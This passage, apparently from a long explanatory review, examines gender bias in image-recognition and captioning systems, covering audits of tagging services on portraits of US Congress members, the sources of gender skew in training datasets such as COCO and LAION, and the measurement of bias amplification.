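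The errors with umbrellas and in kitchens also seem to have gone in different directions. With umbrellas, the baseline overused female words, and in one example it described a man walking down a street with an umbrella as a woman. In kitchens, it mentioned only 0.586 women for every man, well below the human ratio. A stereotype linking women with kitchens would predict too many women, so the baseline's general tendency to use "man" was apparently stronger.

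The baseline's error rate for female snowboarders may be high even though its overall rate for snowboarders, 7.3%, is low. Burns and colleagues do not report how many of the snowboarders were women or how often the baseline got the women's gender wrong. Tang and colleagues report that 90% of COCO's surfboard pictures show only men. If snowboard pictures are similar, roughly one snowboarder in ten is a woman. In that case, if all the errors were on women, the baseline called 73% of female snowboarders men. If it instead got male snowboarders wrong at its usual rate for men, 4.23%, its error rate for female snowboarders would be (7.3% − 0.9 × 4.23%) ÷ 0.1, or about 35%, almost the same as its error rate for women in general.

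## How have tagging systems labelled women in public office?

A tagging system can stereotype a woman even when it gets her gender right and every tag is true, for example by tagging her hair and smile but a man's suit and profession. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision. These commercial services return a short list of tags for each picture, with a confidence score for each tag. The researchers tested them on photographs of members of the 115th US Congress (2017 to 2019).

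Co-author Jeff Lockhart explained in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* (2020) that the project began as a study of the pictures politicians post on Twitter. The team collected 198,170 pictures that they had tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018, far too many to label by hand. A tagging service could label them in minutes, but nobody could check its tags for bias without already knowing what the pictures showed.

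The members' official portraits helped avoid this problem. Everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes, looks at the camera and fills most of the frame, usually in front of a plain background. The researchers also knew each member's gender, age, race and party.

Two of these portraits show Senator Steve Daines of Montana and Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard of California, both in formal clothes in front of a flag. Input's *AI facial recognition software has a gender bias problem* lists Google's tags for each. Daines received "suit", "public speaking", "businessperson" and "official", among others. Roybal-Allard received "television presenter", "smile", "black hair", "chin" and "hairstyle". Both also received "spokesperson".

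### What Google's service reported

| Google Cloud Vision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Detected in tweeted pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Tags for physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Tags for occupation, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Portraits tagged "smile" | over 90% | under 25% |

The detection rates come from a feature, since removed, that located people in a picture and labelled each as a man or a woman. For the tweeted pictures, the researchers compared its results with the men and women identified by human viewers. Women in those pictures may have been smaller or further from the camera, but that can't explain the gap in the portraits.

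The service rarely labelled a congresswoman as a man. Its false-positive rate for men in the portraits was 1.8%, and since each portrait shows one person, those errors must have been in portraits of women. It failed to identify about a quarter of the women as women, so in most of these cases it gave no gender rather than the wrong one. The captioning models in the COCO studies, by contrast, often used the word "man".

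In a regression that controlled for party, race and age, women's portraits received an estimated three times as many tags for physical traits as men's, and men's received about one and a half times as many occupation tags as women's. Clothing tags were more common for men, so the threefold gap applies to faces, hair and bodies, not to appearance in general.

Schwemmer and colleagues also identified the 25 tags most strongly associated with each gender. Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like ‘Daddy Knows Best’* lists the most frequent of these, beginning with "official", "businessperson", "spokesperson", "speaker" and "suit" for men, and "smile", "chin", "outerwear", "hairstyle" and "portrait" for women. Nineteen of the women's 25 tags described appearance, compared with nine of the men's, and six of those nine were about clothing.

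"Girl" was also among the ten most frequent labels for women, though the youngest woman in the data was 34. The men's labels included "gentleman", but none of the three services tagged any man as "boy".

Amazon's and Microsoft's services produced similar patterns on the portraits. Amazon's service tagged men as "attorney" and "executive", and women as "teen", "kid" and "home decor". Microsoft's service tagged congresswomen's portraits with "cake" and "kitchen" when they contained neither. An ordinary accuracy test would catch mistakes like these.

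### How true tags can be biased

Schwemmer and colleagues paid crowd workers to check Google's tags on a sample of 9,250 tweeted pictures, weighted towards rare tags and under-represented groups of members. Each worker saw 30 pictures with five possible tags apiece. Some were tags that Google's service had returned with a confidence of at least 0.75, and the rest came at random from other pictures. At least three people judged each picture. They generally accepted Google's tags and rejected the random ones, and more of them agreed when the confidence score was higher.

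This test measures precision, the share of returned tags that are correct. It reveals little about recall, the share of the things in a picture that the service tags. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have brown hair and wear suits, and a service returns one tag per picture: "brown hair" for every woman and "suit" for every man. Precision is 100% for both genders because every tag is correct. Overall recall is also 50% for both, because each person gets one of two correct tags. The bias appears only when the genders are compared on a single feature, such as brown hair, which the service reports for every woman and no man.

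Schwemmer and colleagues define bias by this kind of comparison, using a standard called conditional demographic parity. For a feature f, a service meets the standard if

P(tag f | f is present, woman) = P(tag f | f is present, man)

Researchers checked the portraits for visible hair and found it on 98% of the women and, leaving out partly bald men, on 90% of the men. Women were about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair, but Google's service tagged "hairstyle" on more than half of them and on almost none of the men.

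Smiles followed a similar pattern. The researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling, but the shares of women and men tagged "smile" differed by more than 65 percentage points. The researchers advise against using this tag at all because people disagree about what counts as a smile.

A small difference in confidence scores could produce a large gap in tags, because a service returns only the tags that score above a cut-off. Google's service returned scores from 0.5 to 1. If "brown hair" usually scored 0.55 on women and 0.45 on men with the same hair, the service would report it for most of the women and few of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues suggest that such differences could come from the training pictures, for example if only men wore suits in them.

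An accuracy test can also miss bias when the labels used as correct answers are skewed. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes this problem with the labels in a collection of faces.

The claim that the tags were both true and biased fits some tags better than others. It works well for the hair tags, since nearly everyone had hair. But "girl" is false for an adult, and no sitting congresswoman was a "television presenter". That second tag is closer to the doctor-nurse error, since Google's service predicted a job from a portrait and its predictions differed for women and men. It was the only occupation the service gave to women more often than to men. Men more often got "white collar worker", "military officer" and "hotel manager", which describe a member of Congress no better, though some carry more authority.

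The crowd workers also checked only tweeted pictures, so their agreement does not show that the portrait tags were correct. The portraits are unusually uniform, but no congresswoman wore a necktie and no congressman had long hair, so some differences in tags reflect dress and hairstyle. The evidence of bias is strongest for features the researchers counted themselves.

Skewed tags can mislead studies that use a tagging system to research something else. Google's service tagged "girl" on about 5% of the pictures tweeted by congresswomen and 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. The tags alone don't show whether the women posted more pictures of girls, or whether both groups posted pictures of themselves and the service called the women girls. Lockhart describes the same problem with party differences. Democrats appeared to tweet more pictures of children, but more of the Democrats were women.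 An earlier study of legislators' pictures had removed all women and ethnic minorities from its data to avoid such biases. Schwemmer and colleagues think removing them should be a last resort.

### The same test on CLIP

Companies decide which tags their commercial services can return, but CLIP's users write their own list and can set the minimum score for a tag, so the effects of both choices are easier to study. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an audit by the model's developer, OpenAI, tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress with two lists of tags. One contained 300 occupations, and the other combined all the tags that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services had returned for the photographs. The researchers examined the tags that scored above 4%, then those above 0.5%.

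CLIP's probabilities for the 300 occupations add up to 100%, so at most 25 tags can reach 4% for any one picture, while up to 200 can reach 0.5%. An even split would give each occupation 0.33%, so the lower cut-off lets in tags with probabilities only slightly above that.

With a cut-off of 4%, the highest-scoring tags for both genders included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Raising the cut-off removed these stereotypes from the results, but the weaker associations were still in the model, and a user who lowered the cut-off to get more tags would see them.

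With the combined list, CLIP's tags were skewed by gender even at the higher cut-off. It attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge".

With the cut-off lowered to 0.5%, CLIP used "executive" and "military person" for both genders, though it had not used them for women at 4%. The tags most typical of men shifted towards clothing, such as "suit" and "tie", but the words that described women's looks remained uncommon for men. Neither cut-off removed both problems, because "executive" was still reserved for men at 4% and "nanny" appeared at 0.5%.

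When Radford and colleagues used CLIP to classify the members in these photographs as men or women, it made no errors, perhaps because the portraits were clear and well centred. CLIP would therefore have received a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong gender words, although it applied the tag "doctor" to men more often than to women.

Agarwal and colleagues present these tests as exploratory and describe most of the results through examples. Their second list also came from services whose own tags were skewed. That alone cannot explain why CLIP labelled men and women differently, since the list was the same for both, but it did limit which stereotypes could appear.

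### Later audits

These results come from commercial services as they stood in 2020 or earlier and from a model released in 2021. Schwemmer and colleagues warned that such services change frequently and that new training data could reduce the biases or create others. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Congress audit on the versions available from 2023 to 2026, so it is unknown whether the three services still tag congresswomen this way.

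The closest later test was of a different service, Clarifai. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) used 400 photographs, half of women and half of men. Half of each group had Down syndrome. Clarifai returned 316 tags about looks for the women and 135 for the men, and most of its tags about education went to men. It used "sexy" only for people its separate gender classifier had labelled female. These results resemble the Congress results, but the photographs came from web searches, stock-photo sites and a collection of famous people, so clothing and pose may have differed more between men and women than in official portraits.

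Rondina and colleagues also tested Amazon Rekognition, but its tags mainly named objects and clothing, which they left out of the comparison. Their results therefore do not show whether Rekognition still describes women by their looks more than it does men.

Other work on these companies' products examines tasks other than naming people's roles and traits. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) tested tools that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men at 14%. It also scored a bare-chested male journalist below 22%, but at 97% once he put on a bra. Microsoft replied that its initial investigation did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) audited gender recognition by Amazon, Google and the face-analysis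 service Face++.

Researchers still use the services to measure what pictures show. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* collected Google Vision's top ten tags for each picture and sorted them into categories, including clothing and facial expression, to look for stereotypes. If Google Vision still reports smiles more readily for women, a study like this could attribute the difference to the pictures. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) used Amazon Rekognition to estimate the gender of people in search results about Holocaust victims, citing earlier evidence that it does this about as well as human coders. That evidence supports using Rekognition to count men and women, but doesn't cover which of their other features it tags.

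## Where do the associations in training pictures come from, and how far do models follow them?

A training collection can pair men with snowboards, or women with nursing, for several reasons. More men than women may snowboard. Photographers and websites may show male snowboarders more often than their numbers warrant, search engines may rank those pictures higher, and caption writers may mention gender or a role for some people but not others. In the search results used to train the doctor-nurse classifier, men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. Those figures alone don't show how much of the imbalance came from the professions themselves and how much came from the way they were pictured.

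### Who does a job, and who appears in its pictures

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared image search results with US employment statistics. In July 2013 the researchers downloaded Google's top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, and three crowd workers judged the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers kept the 45 occupations with usable labels. They dropped firefighters because many pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers labelled male anyway, and hairdressers because many pictures also showed a client.

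Women's share of the pictures broadly followed their share of the job, but was somewhat too low. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, Kay and colleagues' model gives odds of 0.77 to 1 that a picture shows a woman. That is 43.5% women (0.77 ÷ 1.77), which they round to 45% (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). The pictures also seemed to make male-dominated jobs look more male and female-dominated jobs more female, though the evidence fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects lower women's share of the pictures in male-dominated jobs, while in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancel out.

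The pictures also portrayed people differently when their job was unusual for their gender. Kay and colleagues describe a "sexy construction worker problem", in which the women in construction pictures tended to be sexualised caricatures. Across all the jobs, crowd workers rated people of the job's majority gender as more professional and competent, and less inappropriate. The raters' own stereotypes may explain part of this. But a classifier trained on such pictures could have few examples of women in ordinary work clothes, even if the pictures included the right number of women.

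People's preferences may help maintain the skew. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one of eight pictures to illustrate a job in a business presentation, they tended to choose someone of the job's majority gender, even after accounting for how competent or professional the people looked. Search results also had a small effect on beliefs. About 7% of a participant's estimate of the share of women in a job depended on the gender mix of the results they had just seen.

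Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Online images amplify gender bias*. In August 2020 they collected Google's top 100 pictures for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and had three people judge the gender of each face. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so the share of men in a category with score s is (1 + s) ÷ 2.

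The researchers could match 685 of the occupations to US labour statistics. Counting each occupation equally, however many people work in it, the average was 54% men in the workforce (a score of 0.08) and 57.5% men in the pictures (0.15). Text from Google News averaged 0 for the same occupations, on a measure of how closely each job title was associated with words for men and for women. This comparison is looser because the researchers had to rescale the text measure to fit the same range.

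Neither study isolates the effect of the search engine. Kay and colleagues point out that an engine that indexed the web faithfully would still return skewed results if the web's pictures were skewed. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for each picture's rank, and again in pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. This suggests that Google's ranking was not the main cause. However, controlling for rank among the top results can't show what Google left out of them.

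Some evidence on sport comes from photographs that people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Women or girls appeared in 30.2% of the sports pictures that Harrison and colleagues studied there. The researchers compare this share with women's share of US college players in 2019, which was 43.9%, and of adults who took part in a sports activity in England in 2020, which was 45%. The true gap may be a little smaller, because a picture counted only if at least one person had named the sport. People do that less often for women, so the rule may have excluded some sportswomen.

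How researchers choose pictures from such a site also matters. In Visual Genome, a large collection that draws on Flickr, 32.7% of the people labelled "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" were female. Harrison and colleagues studied ManyNames, a smaller collection that other researchers had drawn from Visual Genome, where 47.6% were female. Those researchers had limited the number of pictures per category to get more variety and had not considered gender. The sports pictures in ManyNames were still about 70% male, so a collection can be nearly balanced overall without being balanced within each activity.

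### What captioners leave out and what they add

Captions are incomplete because people leave out whatever seems obvious or unimportant. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give the example that people describe a yellow scooter as yellow but call yellow bananas just bananas. They compared COCO's captions with its separate object labels and found that captioners mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared.

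Misra and colleagues express the chance that a caption mentions something as a sum of two parts:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

All of these probabilities are for one particular picture. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only the left-hand side, so it imitates what people tend to mention and omit. Misra and colleagues built a network that learns, using only captions, to estimate separately whether something is present and whether a person would mention it. Its average precision on 73 kinds of object was 66.8%, compared with 63.7% for a standard design and 76.3% for a network trained on the true object labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between those two.

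People report gender selectively. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) cites research showing that people mention someone's sex more often when it does not fit the traditional role, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". This habit can hide a skew in the pictures from anyone who reads only the captions. Suppose a collection shows 90 male and 10 female surgeons, and captioners mention gender for 10% of the men and 80% of the women. The captions then identify 9 surgeons as male and 8 as female, which looks almost balanced.

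Captioners also add things that the picture does not show. Flickr30k contains more than 30,000 photographs with five captions each, and the researchers who developed its captioning method believed that it yielded only information visible in the picture. Van Miltenburg disputes this, citing a photograph of a blonde woman and a bald man who stand looking at each other, his arms crossed. One captioner described only what was visible. Two others wrote that her boss was scolding or criticising her, and a fourth wrote of a manager talking to an employee about job performance.

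The photograph doesn't show who manages whom, but a captioning model trained on it gets a lower loss for producing "boss" for a picture of a man and a woman in this pose. Collecting five captions per picture doesn't solve the problem if the captioners share a stereotype, and van Miltenburg worries more about such agreement than about captioners who contradict each other. Occupation and status were one of six kinds of unsupported guess that van Miltenburg found in the captions by looking through part of the collection. The others were activity, ethnicity, event, goal and relationship. Van Miltenburg does not estimate how common these guesses are.

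These habits also appear in Dutch and German captions. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German captions for the same 1,014 Flickr30k photographs. Captioners in all three languages made unsupported guesses, and often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. In each language, about twice as many captions began with "a man" as with "a woman": 760 against 367 in English, 517 against 252 in Dutch, and 584 against 296 in German. The ratios are so similar that they probably reflect the photographs more than the languages, though some captioners may also have written "man" when they could not tell the person's gender, as COCO's annotators did.

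### Gender cues outside the person

Pictures of men and women differ in so many ways that a classifier can often predict the gender even when the person is hidden. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call a visual cue a "gender artifact" if it correlates with the gender labels, a classifier can learn it and a human can interpret it. To find such cues, they trained classifiers to tell COCO pictures labelled "female" from those labelled "male", removing different information from the training and test pictures each time.

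Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "female" picture as more female than a randomly chosen "male" one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, background hidden | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's exact outline hidden | 79.6% |
| List of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
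| Person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

Even a classifier given only a picture's average colour, which is three numbers, predicted the gender label better than guessing. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. People labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, and people labelled male filled 13%. For the classifier given only a list of objects, the strongest signs of "male" included snowboards, skateboards and ties, and those of "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears.

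The difference between 79.6% and 70.8% suggests that an outline reveals a fair amount, including hair length and the shape of clothing, so it may have helped the captioning models that Burns and colleagues tested on filled-in outlines. But a rectangle hides everything about the person except their rough size and position, and the classifier still scored 70.8%, so the surroundings must also contain a good deal of information.

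Such cues also appear in OpenImages, another large collection, where a classifier scored 63.0% with rectangles covering the people. A classifier trained on COCO and tested on OpenImages scored 60.7%, which suggests that the two collections share some cues, though weaker ones.

Removing every such cue is impractical because there are so many, and because a tagging system needs most of them. When Meister and colleagues gave a classifier information about only 10 of COCO's 80 object types, chosen at random, it still scored 58.0%, and with 30 types it scored 66.8%. To remove all trace of gender, a developer would have to take out the snowboard, the slope and the rider's pose, leaving little for the system to tag. The researchers also examined an existing method that blanks out whatever reveals gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, and on average it erased about a fifth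 of each picture's background.

An AUC above 50% shows that a classifier trained to detect a cue can find it, but not that a captioning model uses it, and Meister and colleagues don't claim otherwise. When the person was visible, their classifier was also more confident about pictures that went against the pattern, such as a woman playing tennis. Weak cues like colour probably matter most when the person is small, hidden or turned away.

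### Counting people in web-scale collections

COCO is far smaller than the web collections that contrastive models such as CLIP learn from. Until recently, nobody had labelled the people in an entire web collection that large. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using a public collection of about 400 million picture-text pairs, of which they could download 376 million.

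They first ran a detector that draws a box around each person, which gave 277 million boxes. They discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then chose 25,000 boxes for each label. All three models agreed on these, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, where only two did. They used most of the chosen boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the full collection. About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

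The researchers tested the classifier on boxes they had held back from training, and it was right on 97.2% of them. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test included only boxes that were easy enough for the three models to agree on, and the models' shared label counted as the right answer. The classifier scored 95% and 90% on two other collections with existing gender labels. Two people also labelled 648 pictures independently, and neither they nor the classifier confused men with women. The disagreements were over unclear cases, where the classifier sometimes named a gender for a person who was mostly hidden, apparently based on clothing, while the human annotators chose "unclear".

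That last fault means the tool that measures the data also infers gender from context, on a small scale. If the classifier labels half-hidden figures in suits or football kit as men, the audit will slightly overstate how often men appear with suits and football. The effect on the overall count is probably small, since the classifier agreed with human judgments whenever the gender was visible.

Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women. A web caption describes the whole picture, so when everyone in it has the same gender, training can link any word in the caption to that gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that men appeared with crime-related words in the caption 57% more often than expected from their share of the collection. This resembles an earlier finding that OpenAI's CLIP gave men in Congress tags such as "mobster" and "prisoner", although CLIP learned from a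 different collection.

The larger LAION-5B also contains more men than women. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million of its web addresses. Fewer than half still led to the original picture, and the researchers analysed the 79,902 faces they found. One face-analysis program labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the collection, while another labelled more than 70% male. The researchers calculate a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the choice of program affected the result far more than sampling error did.

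Women were over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones by both programs' estimates, with the changeover at about age 30 in one and 40 in the other. A model trained on these pictures would have relatively few examples of women in the age group that includes most senior doctors and politicians. Male faces were also linked with anger and female faces with happiness. This finding is less secure because the program used to label expressions was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test set and may itself be biased towards labelling women's faces as happy.

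### How closely models follow the counts

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test whether a model's gender associations match those in its training data. They took their categories from two published word lists, including the list of occupations and social roles that Guilbeault and colleagues had used for image search. They kept only words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words from the Guilbeault list and 356 from the other.

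For each category, they found every caption containing the word and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. Their score for the data was the share of these pictures that showed women. If 1,000 captions with "nurse" passed this filter and 850 of the pictures showed women, the score for "nurse" would be 0.85.

They then measured the association in CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M, using the similarity between the models' vectors for words and for pictures. For a category c, the researchers calculated

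d(c) = (average similarity of c to pictures of women − average similarity of c to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all these similarities

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.25 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.03, d would be 1. d is positive when the word is closer to pictures of women and negative when it is closer to pictures of men.

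Finally, they plotted each category's d against the share of women in its data and fitted a straight line. R² is the fraction of the variation in d between categories that the line accounts for. With the longer word list, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was looser for the shorter list, which includes more adjectives and other general words.

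The researchers ran a similar test on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. They asked for "a picture of a" followed by each category, aimed for 100 usable pictures that each showed one person, and calculated the share that showed women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the counts from LAION-400M were only a stand-in for its training data.

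These results strongly suggest that the associations in CLIP are tied to its training pictures. Across thousands of categories, words that appear more often with women in the data are generally closer to women in the model. Earlier studies had to compare models with labour statistics, so they could not separate the skew in the workforce from the skew in the pictures.

R² measures only how well the points fit a line, whatever the line's slope. An R² of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the bias in any one word comes from the data, or that the model is 64% as skewed as the data. Suppose women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three jobs, and in 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures a generator makes. The points fit a line perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator has tripled every departure from an even split. R² would also be 1 if a generator showed 10 percentage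 points fewer women for every job than the training pictures did.

The test is also correlational, because Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its associations changed. For CLIP, that would mean training from scratch. The best evidence that the data cause the associations still comes from small experiments such as Tong and Kagal's, in which reversing the gender mix of doctors and nurses in the training pictures also reversed the errors. The LAION results fit this causal explanation at a far larger scale but don't test it directly.

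The line leaves 29% to 43% of the variation in CLIP unexplained, depending on the test pictures. Girrbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is indirect co-occurrence, where a word seldom appears with women but often appears in captions with other words that do. Another is that the relationship may be curved, although fitting curves raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. A third is that the model may amplify some associations more than others. Part of the unexplained variation is probably measurement error, since changing only the test pictures moved R² from 0.57 to 0.71.

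The test also does not measure tagging errors, because it compares the name of a job with pictures of women in general, not pictures of women doing that job. A CLIP model could place "doctor" closer to pictures of men on average and still correctly tag a photograph of a woman with a stethoscope, because the stethoscope outweighs the association.

It is also unclear how much the overall surplus of men matters compared with particular pairings. Girrbach and colleagues say that the 42% and 35% shares explain why CLIP models treat men as the default, but their test did not examine this. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that an imbalance in a dataset does not necessarily produce a matching bias in a model. They cite earlier work on recognising facial expressions, in which unequal numbers of men and women had only a modest effect on the predictions, while links between a gender and particular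 expressions had a strong one. This fits the captioning study by Burns and colleagues, in which balancing the numbers of men and women barely helped.

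## Why can a model be more skewed than the pictures it learned from?

Some models exaggerate the pairings in their training pictures, as the captioning model did with motorcycles and umbrellas. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard measure of this exaggeration, called bias amplification, and applied it to two tagging tasks.

One task used imSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the activity shown and the "agent", the person doing it. The researchers kept 212 activities that people do, in about 60,000 pictures. The other task used COCO, where the model had to identify which of 66 objects a picture contained and whether the person was a man or a woman. Both models scored whole combinations, such as "woman, cooking", and returned the highest-scoring one, so a pairing common in the training data could make up for weak visual evidence.

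For each activity or object o and gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures labelled with both. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions for new pictures minus the score in the training labels, taken for whichever gender had more than half of the training pictures.

Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 16% in the predictions. In the study's abstract, the same result appears as the gap between women and men in percentage points, given as 33% in training (roughly 67 against 33) and 68% in the predictions (84 against 16).

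| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share that appeared more often with men | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Average amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Share that the model amplified | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Average amplification where one gender had over 70% of the pictures | 0.072 | 0.081 |

Cooking was an unusually strong case. Its score changed by about 17 points, compared with an average of 5 for imSitu. The model amplified the skew in fewer than half of the activities. Other large changes included "serving", where the share of men fell from 40.2% to 12.2%, and "tuning", where it rose from 87.8% to 100%.

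### Guessing the majority

The imSitu task was hard. The model was right only about 24% of the time by the standard measure, which requires both the activity and a role in it to be correct. It probably had to guess often, and guessing alone can amplify the skew in its training pictures.

Suppose that 67 of 100 cooks are women, and that half of the pictures are clear enough for a model to identify the cook's gender correctly. Of those 50 cooks, it tags 33.5 as women on average. It tags all of the other 50, whose pictures are unclear, as women, because "woman" is the more likely answer for a cook. In total it tags 83.5 of the 100 as women, close to the 84% in the real predictions. A different share of clear pictures would give a different total, so the match shows only that guessing could produce a gap this large.

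This way of guessing is also the most accurate. The model tags 83.5% of the cooks correctly, and all the cooks it gets wrong are men. If it instead tagged a random 67% of the unclear cooks "woman", its output would have the same gender mix as the training pictures, but only about 78% of its tags would be correct.

Real pictures do not divide neatly into clear and unclear ones. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated what happens when the evidence varies continuously. They assume that the classifier's measurements of each class follow a bell curve, and that the centres of the two curves are D standard deviations apart. If p is the true share of the more common class, the most accurate possible classifier predicts that class for a share of

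1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For cooks, the formula gives these results:

| True share of women | Predicted share, weak evidence (D = 1) | Predicted share, stronger evidence (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 56% |
| 67% | 79% | 70% |
| 80% | 94% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

With weak evidence, amplification grows from 4 to 14 percentage points as the true share rises from 55% to 80%. Above that, it shrinks because the predicted share is already close to 100%. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues found stronger amplification for activities and objects that were already skewed.

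Removing this kind of amplification makes the classifier less accurate. Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind. When training data are scarce, ordinary training gives too much weight to weak cues, and if most of those cues point to one class, the model predicts that class too often. This can happen even when both classes are equally common.

If having to choose one answer were the only cause, amplification would disappear from the model's probabilities. A model that gave every unclear cook a 67% chance of being a woman would average 67% over all cooks. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, checked this on imSitu. Amplification averaged 0.097 in the model's top answers and 0.032 in its probabilities, so about a third of it was there before the model chose an answer. They suspect that overfitting had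 made the model too confident, but did not test this. (Their 0.097 is about twice the 2017 figure for much the same task, so the comparison within their own study is the safer one.)

Recent vision-language models may have a further source of skew. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traced gender associations through the models' layers. For nurses and florists, the association was female in the middle layers but collapsed in the late layers, just before the answer. Guessing the majority gender would make a model more likely to call an ambiguous nurse a woman, so it cannot explain the collapse. Alignment training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, cannot explain all of it either, because a milder collapse occurred in the base model.

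### Measuring each direction separately

In 2021, Wang and Russakovsky described several weaknesses in the 2017 measure. One is that it is based only on pairs in the model's output, so it cannot separate gender-to-role errors from context-to-gender errors.

The measure also doesn't account for base rates, the overall shares of men and women. Men make up about 70% of COCO as a whole but appear in only 56% of its pictures with ovens, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The 2017 measure still counts ovens as linked with men. When the model lowered men's share of the oven pictures by 10 points, it strengthened the stereotype, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

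Equally serious mistakes can also get very different scores. Suppose that 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking, and that two models each make ten mistakes, all in line with the stereotype. The first model misses the ten men who are cooking, so women's share of the tagged cooks rises from 80% to 100%, an amplification of 0.2. The second tags the ten women who aren't cooking as cooking, so women's share rises only to 83%, an amplification of 0.033.

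Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives two scores, one for each direction. Both use the same formula:

BiasAmp = [1 ÷ (|A| × |T|)] × Σₐₜ [yₐₜ × Δₐₜ − (1 − yₐₜ) × Δₐₜ]

A is the set of genders, T is the set of roles or objects, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of items in each. The sum covers every pair of a gender a and a role or object t. The switch yₐₜ is 1 if a and t occur together more often than chance would predict, that is, if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise. Δₐₜ is the difference between the predictions and the true labels, and its definition depends on the direction:

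- gender-to-role: Δₐₜ = P(model predicts t | person is a) − P(t is present | person is a)
- context-to-gender: Δₐₜ = P(model predicts a | t is present) − P(person is a | t is present)

The switch reverses the sign for pairs that are rarer than chance, so making such a pair even rarer also counts as amplification. In the cooking example, both models score 0.1. The first model's gender-to-role Δ is 0 for women and −0.2 for men, and the second's is 0.2 for women and 0 for men.

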